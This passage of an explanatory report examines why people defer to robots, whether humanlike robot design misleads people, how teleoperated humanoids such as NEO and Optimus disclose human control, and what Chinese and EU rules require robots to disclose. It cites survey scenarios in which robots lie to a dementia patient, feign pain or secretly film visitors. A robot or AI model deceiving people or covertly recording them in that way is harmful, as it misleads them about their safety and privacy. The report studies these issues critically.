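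A human researcher had also told people that the helper was there to help, so they may have listened to Pepper more because they trusted the researcher, and not because they dislike robots in charge. But everyone finished the study under the robot in charge, and most did what it told them by the end. A robot can therefore have enough authority to keep people at a task but less influence over what they believe. The customer in the shop might obey a humanoid's instruction to leave and still doubt that the back door is the best way out.

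### Groups of robots

People often go along with a group even when they think it is wrong. Solomon Asch showed this in the 1950s by having actors give the same wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answered. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer et al., 2018) replaced the actors with three Nao robots. Adults gave in to a group of people but not to the robots. Children aged seven to nine were right 87% of the time when alone and 75% of the time with the robots, and 74% of their wrong answers with the robots matched the robots' answers.

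Adults are less resistant when the answer isn't obvious. Salomons and colleagues (2018), in *Humans Conform to Robots*, had 30 adults play a game with no objectively right answers alongside three MyKeepons, small yellow toy robots shaped like snowmen. Participants who saw the robots' choices changed their own to match in 29% of the relevant rounds, compared with 6% for those who didn't see them. Many stopped conforming after the robots made a choice that turned out to be wrong.

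The MyKeepons are much less humanlike than the Naos but had more influence on adults. The two experiments used different tasks, so this doesn't show that adults defer more to less humanlike robots. It suggests that a robot's influence on adults depends more on how unclear the question is than on how humanlike the robot looks. Children are an important exception, because they copied humanoid robots' wrong answers to a question they could usually answer correctly alone. Neither experiment tested whether children would have resisted three box-shaped robots.

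### Changing only the body

*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring, Satterfield and colleagues, 2021) is one of the most direct tests of whether a robot's form affects deference. Participants searched for targets on a screen while a coach urged them to keep practising whenever they asked to stop. The coach was a person, a Nao or a modified Roomba vacuum cleaner, either in the room or on live video. A second study added Baxter, an industrial robot with two arms and a screen for a face. People complied with the robots for up to 11 minutes, though less than with a person. How humanlike the coach was, and whether it was in the room, had only weak effects.

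McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, lists four papers that varied how humanlike a robot was and found no significant effect on compliance. Two are by Geiskkovitch's group and a third is earlier work by Haring's group, so the four results are not independent. McClurg also cites one study that found the opposite: people obeyed a robot security guard more often when they saw it as more humanlike. However, obeying the robot may have made people see it as more humanlike.

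Small experiments can easily miss a real effect. If a humanlike body raised obedience from 50% to 70%, a study with 30 people in each group would fail to detect the difference about two times in three. Holbrook and colleagues' online experiment is more informative because each of its 423 participants faced several disagreements. Its results make a large effect of the body unlikely, at least when people are judging images.

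Robots with no human features can also get people to do things. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, built a serving table on wheels that had no face, arms or voice. They told 44 students that an experiment was over and left each one waiting for course credit. The table then rolled in carrying a tablet that showed an invitation to take a voluntary 300-question survey, and 32 of the students picked up the tablet.

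Students answered an average of 133 questions for a table 95 centimetres high and 81 for one 132 centimetres high, after adjustment for their own age and height. Among humans, by contrast, taller people usually get more compliance. The difference between the tables was only just statistically significant. Students also felt more uncomfortable with the tall table and more often called the short one "cute" or "nice". If liking a robot makes people help it, a small friendly machine might get more compliance than an imposing humanoid. But the students were doing a favour they were free to refuse, so the result concerns persuasion more than deference.

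The broadest evidence is *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021), which combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. It found that humanlike design had a medium-sized positive effect overall, but most of the studies measured how people perceived the robots. It found no positive effect on task performance or perceived safety.

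The meta-analysis counts a result as "positive" if it is one that designers usually want, such as more liking or trust. A study in which a face makes people trust an unreliable robot more would therefore count as positive. The meta-analysis supports the claim that humanlike design changes people's attitudes, but does not show whether it makes them follow bad instructions.

### When an expressive humanoid makes mistakes

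Humanlike behaviour does not seem to make people defer to a robot regardless of its performance. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues found that errors reliably reduced both people's trust in a humanoid and its influence on their decisions.

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes the experiment, in which fifty men each talked with Pepper, a robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half of them, Pepper made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said "uh-huh" as it listened. For the others, it said the same things without moving. After some small talk, each man chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island and ranked five paintings. Pepper argued for a different item and criticised his ranking, and the researchers counted how often he changed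 a decision to match its suggestion.

Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, interrupted, and defended its choices with illogical reasons. Its influence fell by more than half. The men's reported trust dropped sharply too, whether Pepper was expressive or motionless.

The paper argues that expressiveness can make a robot's errors disproportionately damaging to trust. With the expressive robot, the men showed more activity in brain regions used to reason about other minds. Higher levels of the hormone oxytocin were associated with lower trust, which in turn was associated with less influence. de Visser, Krueger and Topoglu (2026) summarise this as people becoming more suspicious of a humanoid that makes errors, especially an expressive one. But the proposed chain from brain activity to oxytocin to behaviour comes from exploratory analyses, and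 further checks gave it only limited support.

The drop in influence is better established, but Pepper's arguments were also worse in the third round, so even a man whose trust hadn't changed would have had less reason to agree with it. Either way, it was sensible for the men to be less swayed once Pepper stopped making sense. The volunteers in the smoke had a harder task because their robot's earlier mistake was in finding a room, they had little time to think, and they couldn't tell from its pointing that it was wrong.

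Topoglu and colleagues varied movement and errors but used the same body, so they tested expressiveness rather than humanlike form. Robots without a humanlike body can be expressive too. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), a four-legged robot showed a sad face after failing a task, apologised and asked for a second chance. The study's 30 users regained 44% of the trust they had lost in one task and 38% in another. The apology didn't make the robot more capable, and most of the regained trust concerned how it communicated.

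### What people expect from a face and a voice

A humanlike body can mislead people even when a robot gives no instructions or advice. A shopper who sees a humanoid's face turned towards her may assume that it has seen her. If it speaks fluently, she may assume that it will understand "mind the child behind you", and if it has hands, that it can catch something she drops. These assumptions about its abilities can lead her to overtrust the robot without obeying it, because she relies on it to do something it can't do.

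The assumptions make sense for people, because someone who looks at you can usually see you, and someone who talks well can usually follow a simple warning. In a robot, these abilities may not go together. Its head may turn towards a sound while the camera that detects people is in its chest. Its language software may interpret the warning correctly while the software that controls its legs never receives it.

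Such a belief can harm someone passing a humanoid in a shop aisle. Suppose that, as with the delivery robot, a bump is as bad as a one-minute delay and stepping aside takes two seconds. The humanoid notices people close to its feet only 90% of the time, but because of its face, a shopper believes the figure is 99%. She walks past closely to save two seconds, when her expected loss from a bump is six. The loss would be far greater with a heavy humanoid that could fall on her. An obedience experiment would not detect this problem, because she never obeyed the robot.

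Some evidence suggests that people infer a robot's other abilities from one ability. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) studied a robot's speed and speech and found that a real improvement can also make people credit the robot with improvements that don't exist. In their survey about the robot that fetched drinks, Lee and colleagues found that people expect tasks they find easy to be easy for a robot. A humanlike body might strengthen that expectation by encouraging people to judge the robot's abilities by their own.

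In the drone experiment, by contrast, people rated the talking humanoid no more intelligent than the machine with a camera, and all three advisers scored around 4 out of 5. It seems people can overestimate a machine even when it doesn't look human. Wagner, who worked on both the smoke experiment and the drone study, told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that people seem to believe robots "know more about the world than they really do".

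Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people defer more to a robot when its features seem to fit the task. A camera on a box looks well suited to classifying images, so a face adds little to people's confidence in it. When the task is something like reading someone's intentions, people may have more confidence in a robot with eyes and facial expressions. If they are right, a face would mislead people most on a pavement or in a shop, where people need to know whether the robot has noticed them and understood what they are about to do.

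Labels can create expectations too. Robinette asked whether people would leave their babies with a robot that carried a sign saying "child-care robot". The volunteers in the smoke may have taken the words "Emergency Guide Robot" to mean that somebody had designed the machine for this purpose and checked that it worked. On a humanoid, the label's effect could combine with that of the body, but measuring how much each contributes would require testing humanoid and non-humanoid robots, each with and without the label.

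### The robots in the experiments and the robots on sale

Little evidence so far shows that a humanlike body in itself causes "inappropriate deference". People follow robots when they shouldn't, in smoke and in simulated drone strikes, but they also follow a machine with pointers and a box with a camera. When experimenters changed the body and kept the rest roughly constant, it made little or no difference to whether people deferred. There is better evidence that people overestimate machines when they can't check the answer, and that they go along with a robot in an official role.

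These results can't simply be applied to the humanoids now entering shops and theme parks, because the experiments used different machines.

| Robot | Body | What the experiment varied |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Guide Robot (Robinette and colleagues) | Wheels, LEDs and arms for pointing | Earlier navigation |
| Nao (Cormier and colleagues) | Humanoid, 58 cm tall | Robot or person in charge |
| Nao, Roomba and Baxter (Haring and colleagues) | From a vacuum cleaner to a small humanoid | Form and presence |
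| RoboThespian (Holbrook and colleagues) | Life-sized humanoid that doesn't walk | Presence, then form on a screen |
| Pepper (Saunderson and Nejat) | Humanlike upper body on a wheeled base | Role, rewards and penalties |
| Pepper (Topoglu and colleagues) | The same | Errors and expressiveness |

Pepper is about 1.2 metres tall and has no legs, and humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire* calls it "semi humanoid". Many humanoids now on sale walk on two legs. Unitree's G1, for example, is about 1.3 metres tall, weighs about 35 kilograms and has a dark visor instead of a face. Its legs make it more humanlike than Pepper, but Pepper is more humanlike in other ways, with large eyes and a design meant for conversation.

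The differences could affect deference in either direction. An adult-sized robot that walks up to people may be harder to refuse than a Nao, or it may make them uncomfortable, as the taller serving table did. Several of the robots in these studies also followed scripts or relied on hidden operators, while a robot that uses a current language model can answer objections and explain its reasons. The drone study suggests that talking makes a machine slightly more influential, but its advisers chose from prepared remarks.

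Legs can also mislead people about how quickly a robot can stop. A walking person can stop almost at once, so a shopper may assume that a walking humanoid can too, but the Carnegie Mellon work on safe stopping shows that it may need to steady itself first. People wouldn't learn this from being around Pepper, which moves on wheels.

Companies will also rarely give a robot a humanlike body without changing anything else. A shop that puts a humanoid in a staff uniform by the door gives it a role and a physical presence as well as a human shape. Customers may then do what it says because of its role and presence, even if the shape adds nothing, and they would have the same reasons to follow a kiosk on wheels in the same uniform.

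## What would honest self-presentation consist of?

A customer who sees a humanoid robot in a staff uniform may conclude that it can see her and will understand a warning, even though the shop has said nothing false. Philosophers disagree about whether this is deception and when it is wrong. Their answers lead to different designs, because a company can correct a false statement with a true one but may have to redesign a face that misleads people.

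### Deception about the world, missing abilities and hidden ones

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher calls a robot's signal deceptive if it violates the expectations people usually attach to such a signal and this serves some further purpose. That purpose may be the robot's own, but it is often that of the company that built it. He distinguishes three kinds of deception by what the signal is about.

| Kind | What the signal misleads people about | Example |
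|---|---|---|
| External state | The world outside the robot | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment |
| Superficial state | An ability or inner state that the robot lacks | A robot's eyes seem to look at people but can't see |
| Hidden state | An ability or inner state that the robot has | The eyes turn away while another camera records |

Danaher argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. We can't observe other people's feelings directly, so we judge them from behaviour. Facts about what someone is made of don't override this. If a person who acted normally turned out to have hardly any brain tissue, we would still take her feelings seriously. So if a robot always acts affectionately in every respect, people have good reason to treat its affection as real. Danaher calls this view *ethical behaviourism*.

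He adds that painted eyes shouldn't convince anyone that a robot can see, and that people should check further, for example whether it can describe their clothes or whether its gaze follows them. An owner can do this over several weeks, but a shopper who meets a humanoid in an aisle has a few seconds. The argument also works better for feelings than for abilities. Behaviour may be the best evidence of affection, but engineers can measure how often a robot detects a person at its feet. A face that suggests the robot detects people more often than it does misleads shoppers about something the company could have measured and told them.

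Danaher objects much more strongly to hidden abilities. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thick relations, such as friendship, which carry duties of loyalty, and thin ones, such as a purchase, which carry few. A robot sold as a companion can enter a thick relation with its owner, so it betrays her if it secretly records her for an advertiser. But Danaher expects self-driving cars and robot baristas to remain in thin relations, and a bystander's relation to a robot is thinner still. If the companion robot secretly films a plumber in the owner's kitchen, he can object, but not on grounds of loyalty.

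Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger's *Robot Eyes Wide Shut* (2019), which Danaher discusses, would protect the plumber better. They object to *dishonest anthropomorphism*, in which humanlike features give a false impression of what a robot is doing. People respond to such features automatically, so someone who sees a robot's eyes turn away assumes that it isn't looking and doesn't allow for a second camera or infrared vision. Leong and Selinger want robots to signal what they are doing and how they work differently from people, which would help anyone in the room.

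Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot's appearance and behaviour can deceive people about its abilities even if nobody intended it. In their view, such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. This test suits bystanders best, since a collision hurts them just as much if the designer meant well. It also demands more of companies, which would have to find out what people believe about their robots.

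In the passage Danaher quotes, Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel (2018) defend humanlike cues by arguing that they trigger immediate emotional reactions and don't require false beliefs. On this view, a shopper who sees a robot's head turn left can step right without believing the head sees anything. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions that machines create to stage magic. But a shopper, unlike a theatre audience, may not know that they are watching a show.

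The value of a cue that misleads only a few people still depends on how badly they can get hurt. Suppose a humanoid's gaze saves 1,000 shoppers one second each, but 20 of them take it to mean the robot has seen them and step close. If the robot fails to detect two of those 20 and bumps into them, the gaze is worth having only if each bump is no worse than a 500-second delay. A bump from a small padded robot might be that minor, but one from a heavy robot that can fall on people would not be.

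### Which deceptions people object to

Andres Rosero and colleagues surveyed 498 people about Danaher's three kinds of robot deception, in a study summarised in AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024). Each participant read one of three stories. In the first, a robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her late husband would be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot filmed a visitor without disclosing it. In the third, a robot working in a shop complained of pain while moving furniture, and someone took over its work.

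People disapproved most of the secret filming, and most of those who read that story said nothing could justify it. They disapproved less of the false pain, which about half considered unjustifiable. They accepted the lie to the patient most readily, because it spared her distress. They tended to blame developers or owners for the deceptions they found unacceptable.

Like Danaher, the people surveyed objected most to hidden abilities. But many also objected to the robot pretending to feel pain, although Danaher thinks such displays usually aren't deceptive. The survey used only one story for each kind of deception, so people may have been reacting to the loss of privacy in one story and the kindness of the lie in another, rather than to the difference between hidden abilities and false statements. They might have ranked the deceptions differently if one story had described a child stepping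 in front of a robot because the child thought its fake eyes could see. Disapproval is also a poor measure of danger, since people objected most to the hidden camera, but false signs of ability are more likely to lead someone into a robot's path.

### Eyes that don't see and speech without understanding

A robot with dummy eyes and a camera in its chest can mislead people into thinking it sees more or less than it does. A shopper in front of its face may think it has seen her when she is too close to its feet for the chest camera. Another shopper may think it can't see him because its face points elsewhere, while the camera records him. A label that reads "This robot's eyes are decorative" helps the first shopper but may falsely reassure the second that he isn't being recorded. Putting the robot's cameras where its eyes are helps both, as long as it has no cameras elsewhere.

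Speech is harder to correct because fluency is useful. Suppose a visitor tells a household humanoid, "Careful, the pan is hot", and it replies, "Thanks, I'll be careful", although the software that moves its arms never received the warning. Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell, who made the case for deceptive robots in an interview with Gizmodo, argue that different conversations have different norms. A friend who says of a bad poem "you must have put a lot of work into it" stays within the norms of politeness. The norms for answering a warning are stricter, because the visitor may stop watching the pan once the robot replies.

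The reply would fail Danaher's consistency test as soon as the robot reached for the pan, but by then it would be too late. A safer design would let the robot confirm only what its control software has done, for example "I've stopped my arm", and otherwise say that it can't act on the warning.

### A remote worker inside the robot

A humanoid robot controlled remotely by a person appears to have a skill it lacks, and it hides the fact that someone is observing through it. Danaher asks whose motives the signals serve whenever a robot is deceptive. He names the question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who wrote another man's love letters. The comparison applies almost literally here because a hidden person is acting through the robot.

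Tesla has disclosed the human role in its Optimus demonstrations inconsistently. In January 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, posted a video of Optimus folding a shirt, then added that the robot couldn't yet do this autonomously. At a Tesla event that October, Optimus robots moved among guests, and in a widely shared video one of them told a guest that a human was assisting it. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* mentions an Optimus that was apparently controlled remotely at a 2025 event.

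Makers' videos often don't say whether the robot is autonomous. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten of them on 28 October. Three, all from the company Figure, came with a statement that the robot was autonomous, one had a partial label and five had none. The site couldn't check the tenth. This is a small sample from a small website, but many people form their first idea of a humanoid's abilities from such videos.

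1X, a Norwegian-American company that sells a humanoid called NEO for household chores at $20,000 or $499 a month, has told its customers more. In July, Mielnik (2026) expected NEO to be in American homes by the end of the year, with operators steering it at first (*Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*). In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that NEO was on sale but was controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

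1X's product page for its home robot, *NEO*, promises "basic autonomy" and offers a "Scheduled Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee remotely supervises chores the robot doesn't know. According to BGR, the employee can see and hear the home through the robot. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that operators would do most of the work at first. Yet 1X's website also said that NEO "works autonomously by default", a line quoted by The NESS (2025). These statements can both be true if NEO runs without an operator for most of the day but operators do most of the chores. A customer who read only the line about autonomy would misjudge how much of the housework the robot does by itself.

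NEO also signals who is controlling it. It has a ring of light on each ear, and BGR reports that the ears light up blue when an operator takes over. Owners schedule operator sessions in an app and can end them at any time. They can also bar the robot from certain rooms and have people blurred in the operator's view.

These controls serve the owner better than her visitors. 1X's page says the same rings also show battery and "attention", so a visitor has to know which meaning applies, and the color blue does not itself suggest a person in California. NEO can also collect data when it works alone, so the absence of blue does not guarantee privacy. Računalniške novice quotes Børnich telling buyers, "If you buy this product, you agree to this social contract", but the plumber neither bought NEO nor agreed to the contract. Owners can opt out of having their data used to improve NEO, according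 to 1X's answers in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, but the plumber has no account in which to do so.

Disclosing when a remote operator is in control matters for safety as well as privacy. If someone warns NEO about a child behind it during a remote session, the operator may understand. An hour later, the robot may be controlled by software that does not understand such warnings. A visitor who had talked to the operator would have good evidence, by Danaher's standard, that the robot understands warnings, but that evidence would reflect the operator's abilities rather than the software's. The robot should therefore announce the end of a session as clearly as its start.

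### The humanoid that sits down

In September 2026, Agility Robotics' *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026) introduced a two-legged robot for warehouses and factories. Earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), the new one watches for people and avoids them, stops or sits down, and it gives visual and sound cues when it is about to move. In the company's video, a person comes round a corner and the robot drops towards the floor. Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) describes the robot as cowering "in apparent fear".

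Sitting down is primarily a safety function, since a humanoid that loses power while standing can fall. Heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the emergency stop on an earlier Digit keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Sitting also reduces the area in which a falling robot can hit someone. If a humanoid is 1.75 metres tall standing and one metre tall sitting, it can hit people within roughly those distances when it topples, so sitting shrinks the danger zone from 9.6 to 3.1 square metres. This protects people even if they have their backs turned to the robot.

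Digit 5 sits because its sensors have detected someone, so sitting is also an honest signal, though of something narrower than fear. A worker who sees it sit can usually infer that it has detected a person, but not whether that person is her or a colleague behind her. If the robot stays standing, she learns even less. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, told *Ars Technica* that the response varies with the kind of human presence the system detects. The system may have determined that stopping is enough, or it may not have detected her.

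No one has shown that the robot's look of fear corresponds to any state in the robot. Danaher would not call the look deceptive merely because a machine produces it. Sharkey and Sharkey would ask what people do as a result. If they keep their distance from a robot that seems frightened, the mistake does no harm. But a child might come closer to comfort it, and a worker might think it has collapsed and try to lift it. Bector and colleagues gave their fearful robot arm a shiver to make the motion recognisable. A shiver on Agility's Digit 5 would add to the impression of fear without making the robot safer.

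Agility doesn't rely only on its robot sitting down when its cameras detect someone. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes two other safeguards for the robot, which ships in 2027. A manager can stop a robot instantly with a pendant, and the system's sensing extends beyond the robot's own sensors. Both safeguards cover cases in which the robot's cameras miss someone, so it doesn't sit.

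### What changes when people are told

Disclosure can change what people believe about a robot, but the wording matters. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with a Nao robot. Some learned that it lacks human capacities such as emotions, self-consciousness and an understanding of other people. These children saw the robot as less alive and less humanlike than the others did and trusted it less, but they felt just as close to it. Earlier research had suggested that telling children about a robot's mechanical nature makes no such difference. A statement like "I am a machine" may be too general to correct any particular belief. Similarly, Holbrook's participants kept following a robot that had called itself fallible.

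The same group tested disclosure of remote control in *The Wizard and I* (2022). A person controlled the Nao for all 168 children, aged seven to ten, but only some of the children knew. Those who knew considered the robot less autonomous and less humanlike, but their trust in it and closeness to it didn't change. Both studies offer some reassurance to companies that fear openness will spoil children's relationships with their robots. Neither study shows that disclosure makes children safer. Testing that would require observing whether children keep their fingers away from the robot's joints.

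Lowering expectations in advance has a similar problem. In *Judging a Bot by Its Cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) gave 24 people either high or low expectations of a robot pet before they met it. People with low expectations were less disappointed afterwards and rated the robot as more competent. The study was small, but the result raises a safety concern. If modest claims make an unchanged robot seem more capable, they may reduce disappointment without reducing overtrust. Lee and colleagues' spoken warning about soft drinks also protected the robot's reputation more than it helped the customer. A notice should therefore name a limit that people can act on, such as "I can't see behind me."

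### Principles and the reasons for them

**A robot shouldn't look more capable than it is.** People see the body before they read a notice, and bystanders may never read it. NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores (Vargas, 2026, *Home robots can already walk*). A visitor who sees capable hands may pass it a glass. A robot's appearance also shouldn't understate what its cameras can see or how far it can reach, because people then stand too close or don't know that someone can see them.

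**The state a signal reports should directly trigger the signal.** Otherwise the signal can be wrong because of a software fault, or because a designer wants the robot to seem attentive. A car's brake light is one example of a directly triggered signal, and a camera light is another. Meta's Quest Pro headset has lights that warn people nearby that its sensors may detect them, and Meta designed the lights so that malicious software can't disable them remotely. An uncertainty signal is harder to build this way, because the software has to estimate the robot's uncertainty as well as report it.

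**A missing signal shouldn't imply safety.** Suppose a humanoid has a lamp that lights up when it detects someone, and it fails to detect ten of the 1,000 people it meets. If the lamp means "keep away", those ten get no warning. If it means "person detected", they can see that it is dark and keep their distance. A dark lamp calls for caution whether the robot has missed them or the bulb has failed. But if the robot detects someone else nearby in four of the ten cases, the lamp will be lit for 994 people, four of them undetected. A lit lamp cuts the risk of being undetected only from 1% to 0.4%, so it shouldn't invite anyone to come close. A lamp that shows the direction of the detected person would work better.

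**A signal should tell people what they can do.** Visitors to the Munich museum recognised a red light as an error but couldn't tell whether to help or walk past. Instructions are risky when they depend on more than the robot can know, as "cross now" does. A robot can safely tell people how to stop it or how far away to stay, because both concern only the robot.

**People should be able to recognise a failed signal.** In Cohen and colleagues' study, contradictory signals didn't make participants less confident, so designers can't assume that people will notice a fault by themselves. The robot has to check its own lamp and loudspeaker, and do something visible when one fails. Sitting down is a good choice because it also reduces the danger.

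### A household humanoid and a visiting plumber

Suppose a plumber comes to repair a sink while an operator is using NEO to fold laundry next door. NEO is about 1.68 metres tall, weighs 30 kilograms and walks at 1.4 metres per second. The *Wall Street Journal* tested it and found that it sometimes lost its balance, as Računalniške novice reports. Børnich has said it can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The table shows how the principles could apply to such a robot. Apart from the blue rings, the features are proposals that 1X hasn't announced.

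| Situation | What the plumber notices | What switches it on | What he can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO is on its feet | Notice on the chest: "Can fall. Stay two metres away." | Nothing; the notice is permanent | Keep his distance or ask the owner to seat it |
| Cameras can record | Open shutter over the lenses | The shutter itself | Close it, which also makes NEO sit |
| Someone can see or steer remotely | Blue rings, and a voice: "A person is operating this robot" | The live video connection | Press a button on the chest to end the session |
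| The session ends | Voice: "No one is operating me now. I may not understand you." | Loss of that connection | Stop relying on spoken warnings |
| NEO is about to stand or walk | A two-second tone | Software that keeps the legs still until the tone ends | Step back |

A shutter is better than a camera lamp because the plumber can see that it covers the lens, whereas a lamp that is off might just be broken while the camera is on. The microphones need a separate switch that cuts their power. The blue rings should also come on when the owner is piloting, since 1X lets her steer NEO from anywhere and her guests have the same reasons to know. The voice doesn't have to name the operator. The Robot Report recommends both openness about remote control and anonymity for the people who do it.

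The two-second tone follows from NEO's height. If the plumber is standing right next to the robot, he needs about 1.2 seconds to walk out of range of a fall, which leaves 0.8 seconds to react. That is very little time for someone lying under a sink, so NEO should stay out of the kitchen while the plumber works there, or sit down as Digit 5 does.

To make failures visible, 1X could build the circuit so that the operator receives video only while current flows through the rings. If the rings broke, the operator would lose the picture and NEO would sit down. A sensor could check the loudspeaker in the same way.

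The design has drawbacks. If people come near NEO 40 times a day and it spends ten seconds each time sitting down and getting up, it loses almost seven minutes. The plumber can also end a session that the owner has paid for. This may annoy her, but she can start another after he leaves, whereas he can't undo the recording.

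## What must robots disclose under laws and standards?

As of December 2026, the law requires much less than the notice, shutter and warning tone proposed for the plumber's kitchen. Legislators have dealt most directly with identity. Rules on disclosing a machine's intent mainly protect people who work with it, and makers explain its limits mostly to whoever buys or runs it. None of the main rules and standards requires a robot to show passers-by how uncertain it is.

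### Identity: "I am a robot"

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. The draft would require a humanoid to indicate continuously that it is a robot while it is switched on, according to Xinhua, China's state news agency. The ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on its plan to write the standard, so the requirements may change and no maker has to comply yet.

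*China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standard targets humanoids in home care, elderly care, childcare and public services, and that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. In these settings, the ministry worries mostly about users becoming attached to robots. It also wants to stop robots from encouraging emotional dependence and to require them to get the user's agreement before intimate contact.

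A continuous reminder that the machine is a robot could help a small child or a person with dementia who thinks of it as a companion. It would add little for a shopper, who can already see that a Unitree G1 is a robot. It also wouldn't necessarily make her question the robot's instructions, since people have followed machines that were clearly not human.

The reminder's usefulness also depends on how the robot gives it, which the published summary does not specify. A robot that spoke it every 30 seconds would repeat it 960 times in an eight-hour shift, and people would soon stop listening. A mark on the robot's chest would be silent, but blind customers couldn't see it.

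The draft would also give each robot a tamper-proof identifier so that investigators can trace an incident to whoever is responsible. This could help someone a robot has knocked over, if she or the police can find and read the identifier.

Two days before the proposal, China's science ministry issued ethical guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots in general, not only humanoids. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry prominent markers and must not hide that they are non-human or imitate people in ways that could cause mistaken identity.

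Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 (Daws, *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*, 2026). A later date, 2 December 2026, applies only to the marking of AI-generated content by certain systems already on the market (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule does not apply where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", an exception that probably covers most robots on a pavement. It is also unclear whether a delivery robot "interacts directly" with a pedestrian it drives past.

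The article's rules on hidden abilities are more useful to bystanders. A shop whose robot reads customers' emotions, or sorts them by biometric traits, generally has to inform everyone exposed to the system, including people who never speak to the robot. But the article only requires disclosure of AI, so it doesn't require a robot to announce that a remote operator is speaking through it.

A 2026 change to the AI Act has made it harder to determine how the Act applies to robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, explains that only the provisions listed in the Act's Article 2(2) now apply to machinery. In the original Act, that list omits Article 50, but the list concerns only high-risk AI systems, such as some safety components. A humanoid's conversation software isn't normally a safety component, so Article 50 probably still applies to it.

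### Intent: "I am about to move"

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has the most explicit rule on intent. It covers many kinds of robot, though not ordinary cars. Its section on ergonomics requires makers of certain autonomous machines to ensure that, where relevant, each machine communicates its "planned actions (such as what it is going to do and why)" in a way that operators can understand.

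The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027, a date corrected from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machine safety consultancy. The older Machinery Directive, which has no such clause, applies until then.

The clause on planned actions refers to "operators", meaning people who install, run, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. That leaves out most bystanders, such as pedestrians and shoppers. The regulation has a separate term, "exposed person", for anyone in the zone where a machine could hurt them, but the clause doesn't use it.

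The clause also applies only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". A maker might argue that this excludes a robot whose neural network stops learning before it leaves the factory, although its behaviour is just as hard for a bystander to predict.

An older and simpler rule also protects exposed persons. If neither the operator nor the control system can make sure the danger zone is empty, the machine must give a sound or light warning before it starts, and people must have time to get out or prevent the start. The warning tone proposed for NEO works this way. The rule suits a machine that stands still between jobs better than one that moves among people all day. A delivery robot that beeped at every start would beep at every kerb and crossing, and the rule doesn't require a robot already in motion to warn pedestrians that it is about to turn.

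### Limits and uncertainty

Machinery law also requires warnings about dangers that the maker cannot design out. A notice that a humanoid can fall would fit this rule. An unsupervised machine must give a warning by sound or light when a fault could endanger people. This second rule covers a detected breakdown, such as a failed motor, but fits a perception error poorly. For example, the delivery robot in Tallinn misread a traffic light, though its parts may all have been working.

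Future rules will require more disclosure about limits, but to different people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. The European Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation instead.

The AI Act's requirements include giving the organisation that uses a system instructions that state its accuracy, its limitations and the circumstances in which it may become dangerous. A shop might therefore learn that its humanoid detects people poorly at close range, but customers near the robot would not know this unless the shop put up a sign.

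Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the Commission having until August 2028 to make this transfer. They imagine a forklift with AI-controlled emergency braking. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the system doesn't recognise him, so the brake doesn't engage. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

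Their example supports requiring records more than it supports requiring live warnings, because a system that hasn't recognised a person may not detect a problem to warn about. The law could still require the employer to post a notice, where people on foot can read it, listing the conditions in which the brake is unreliable.

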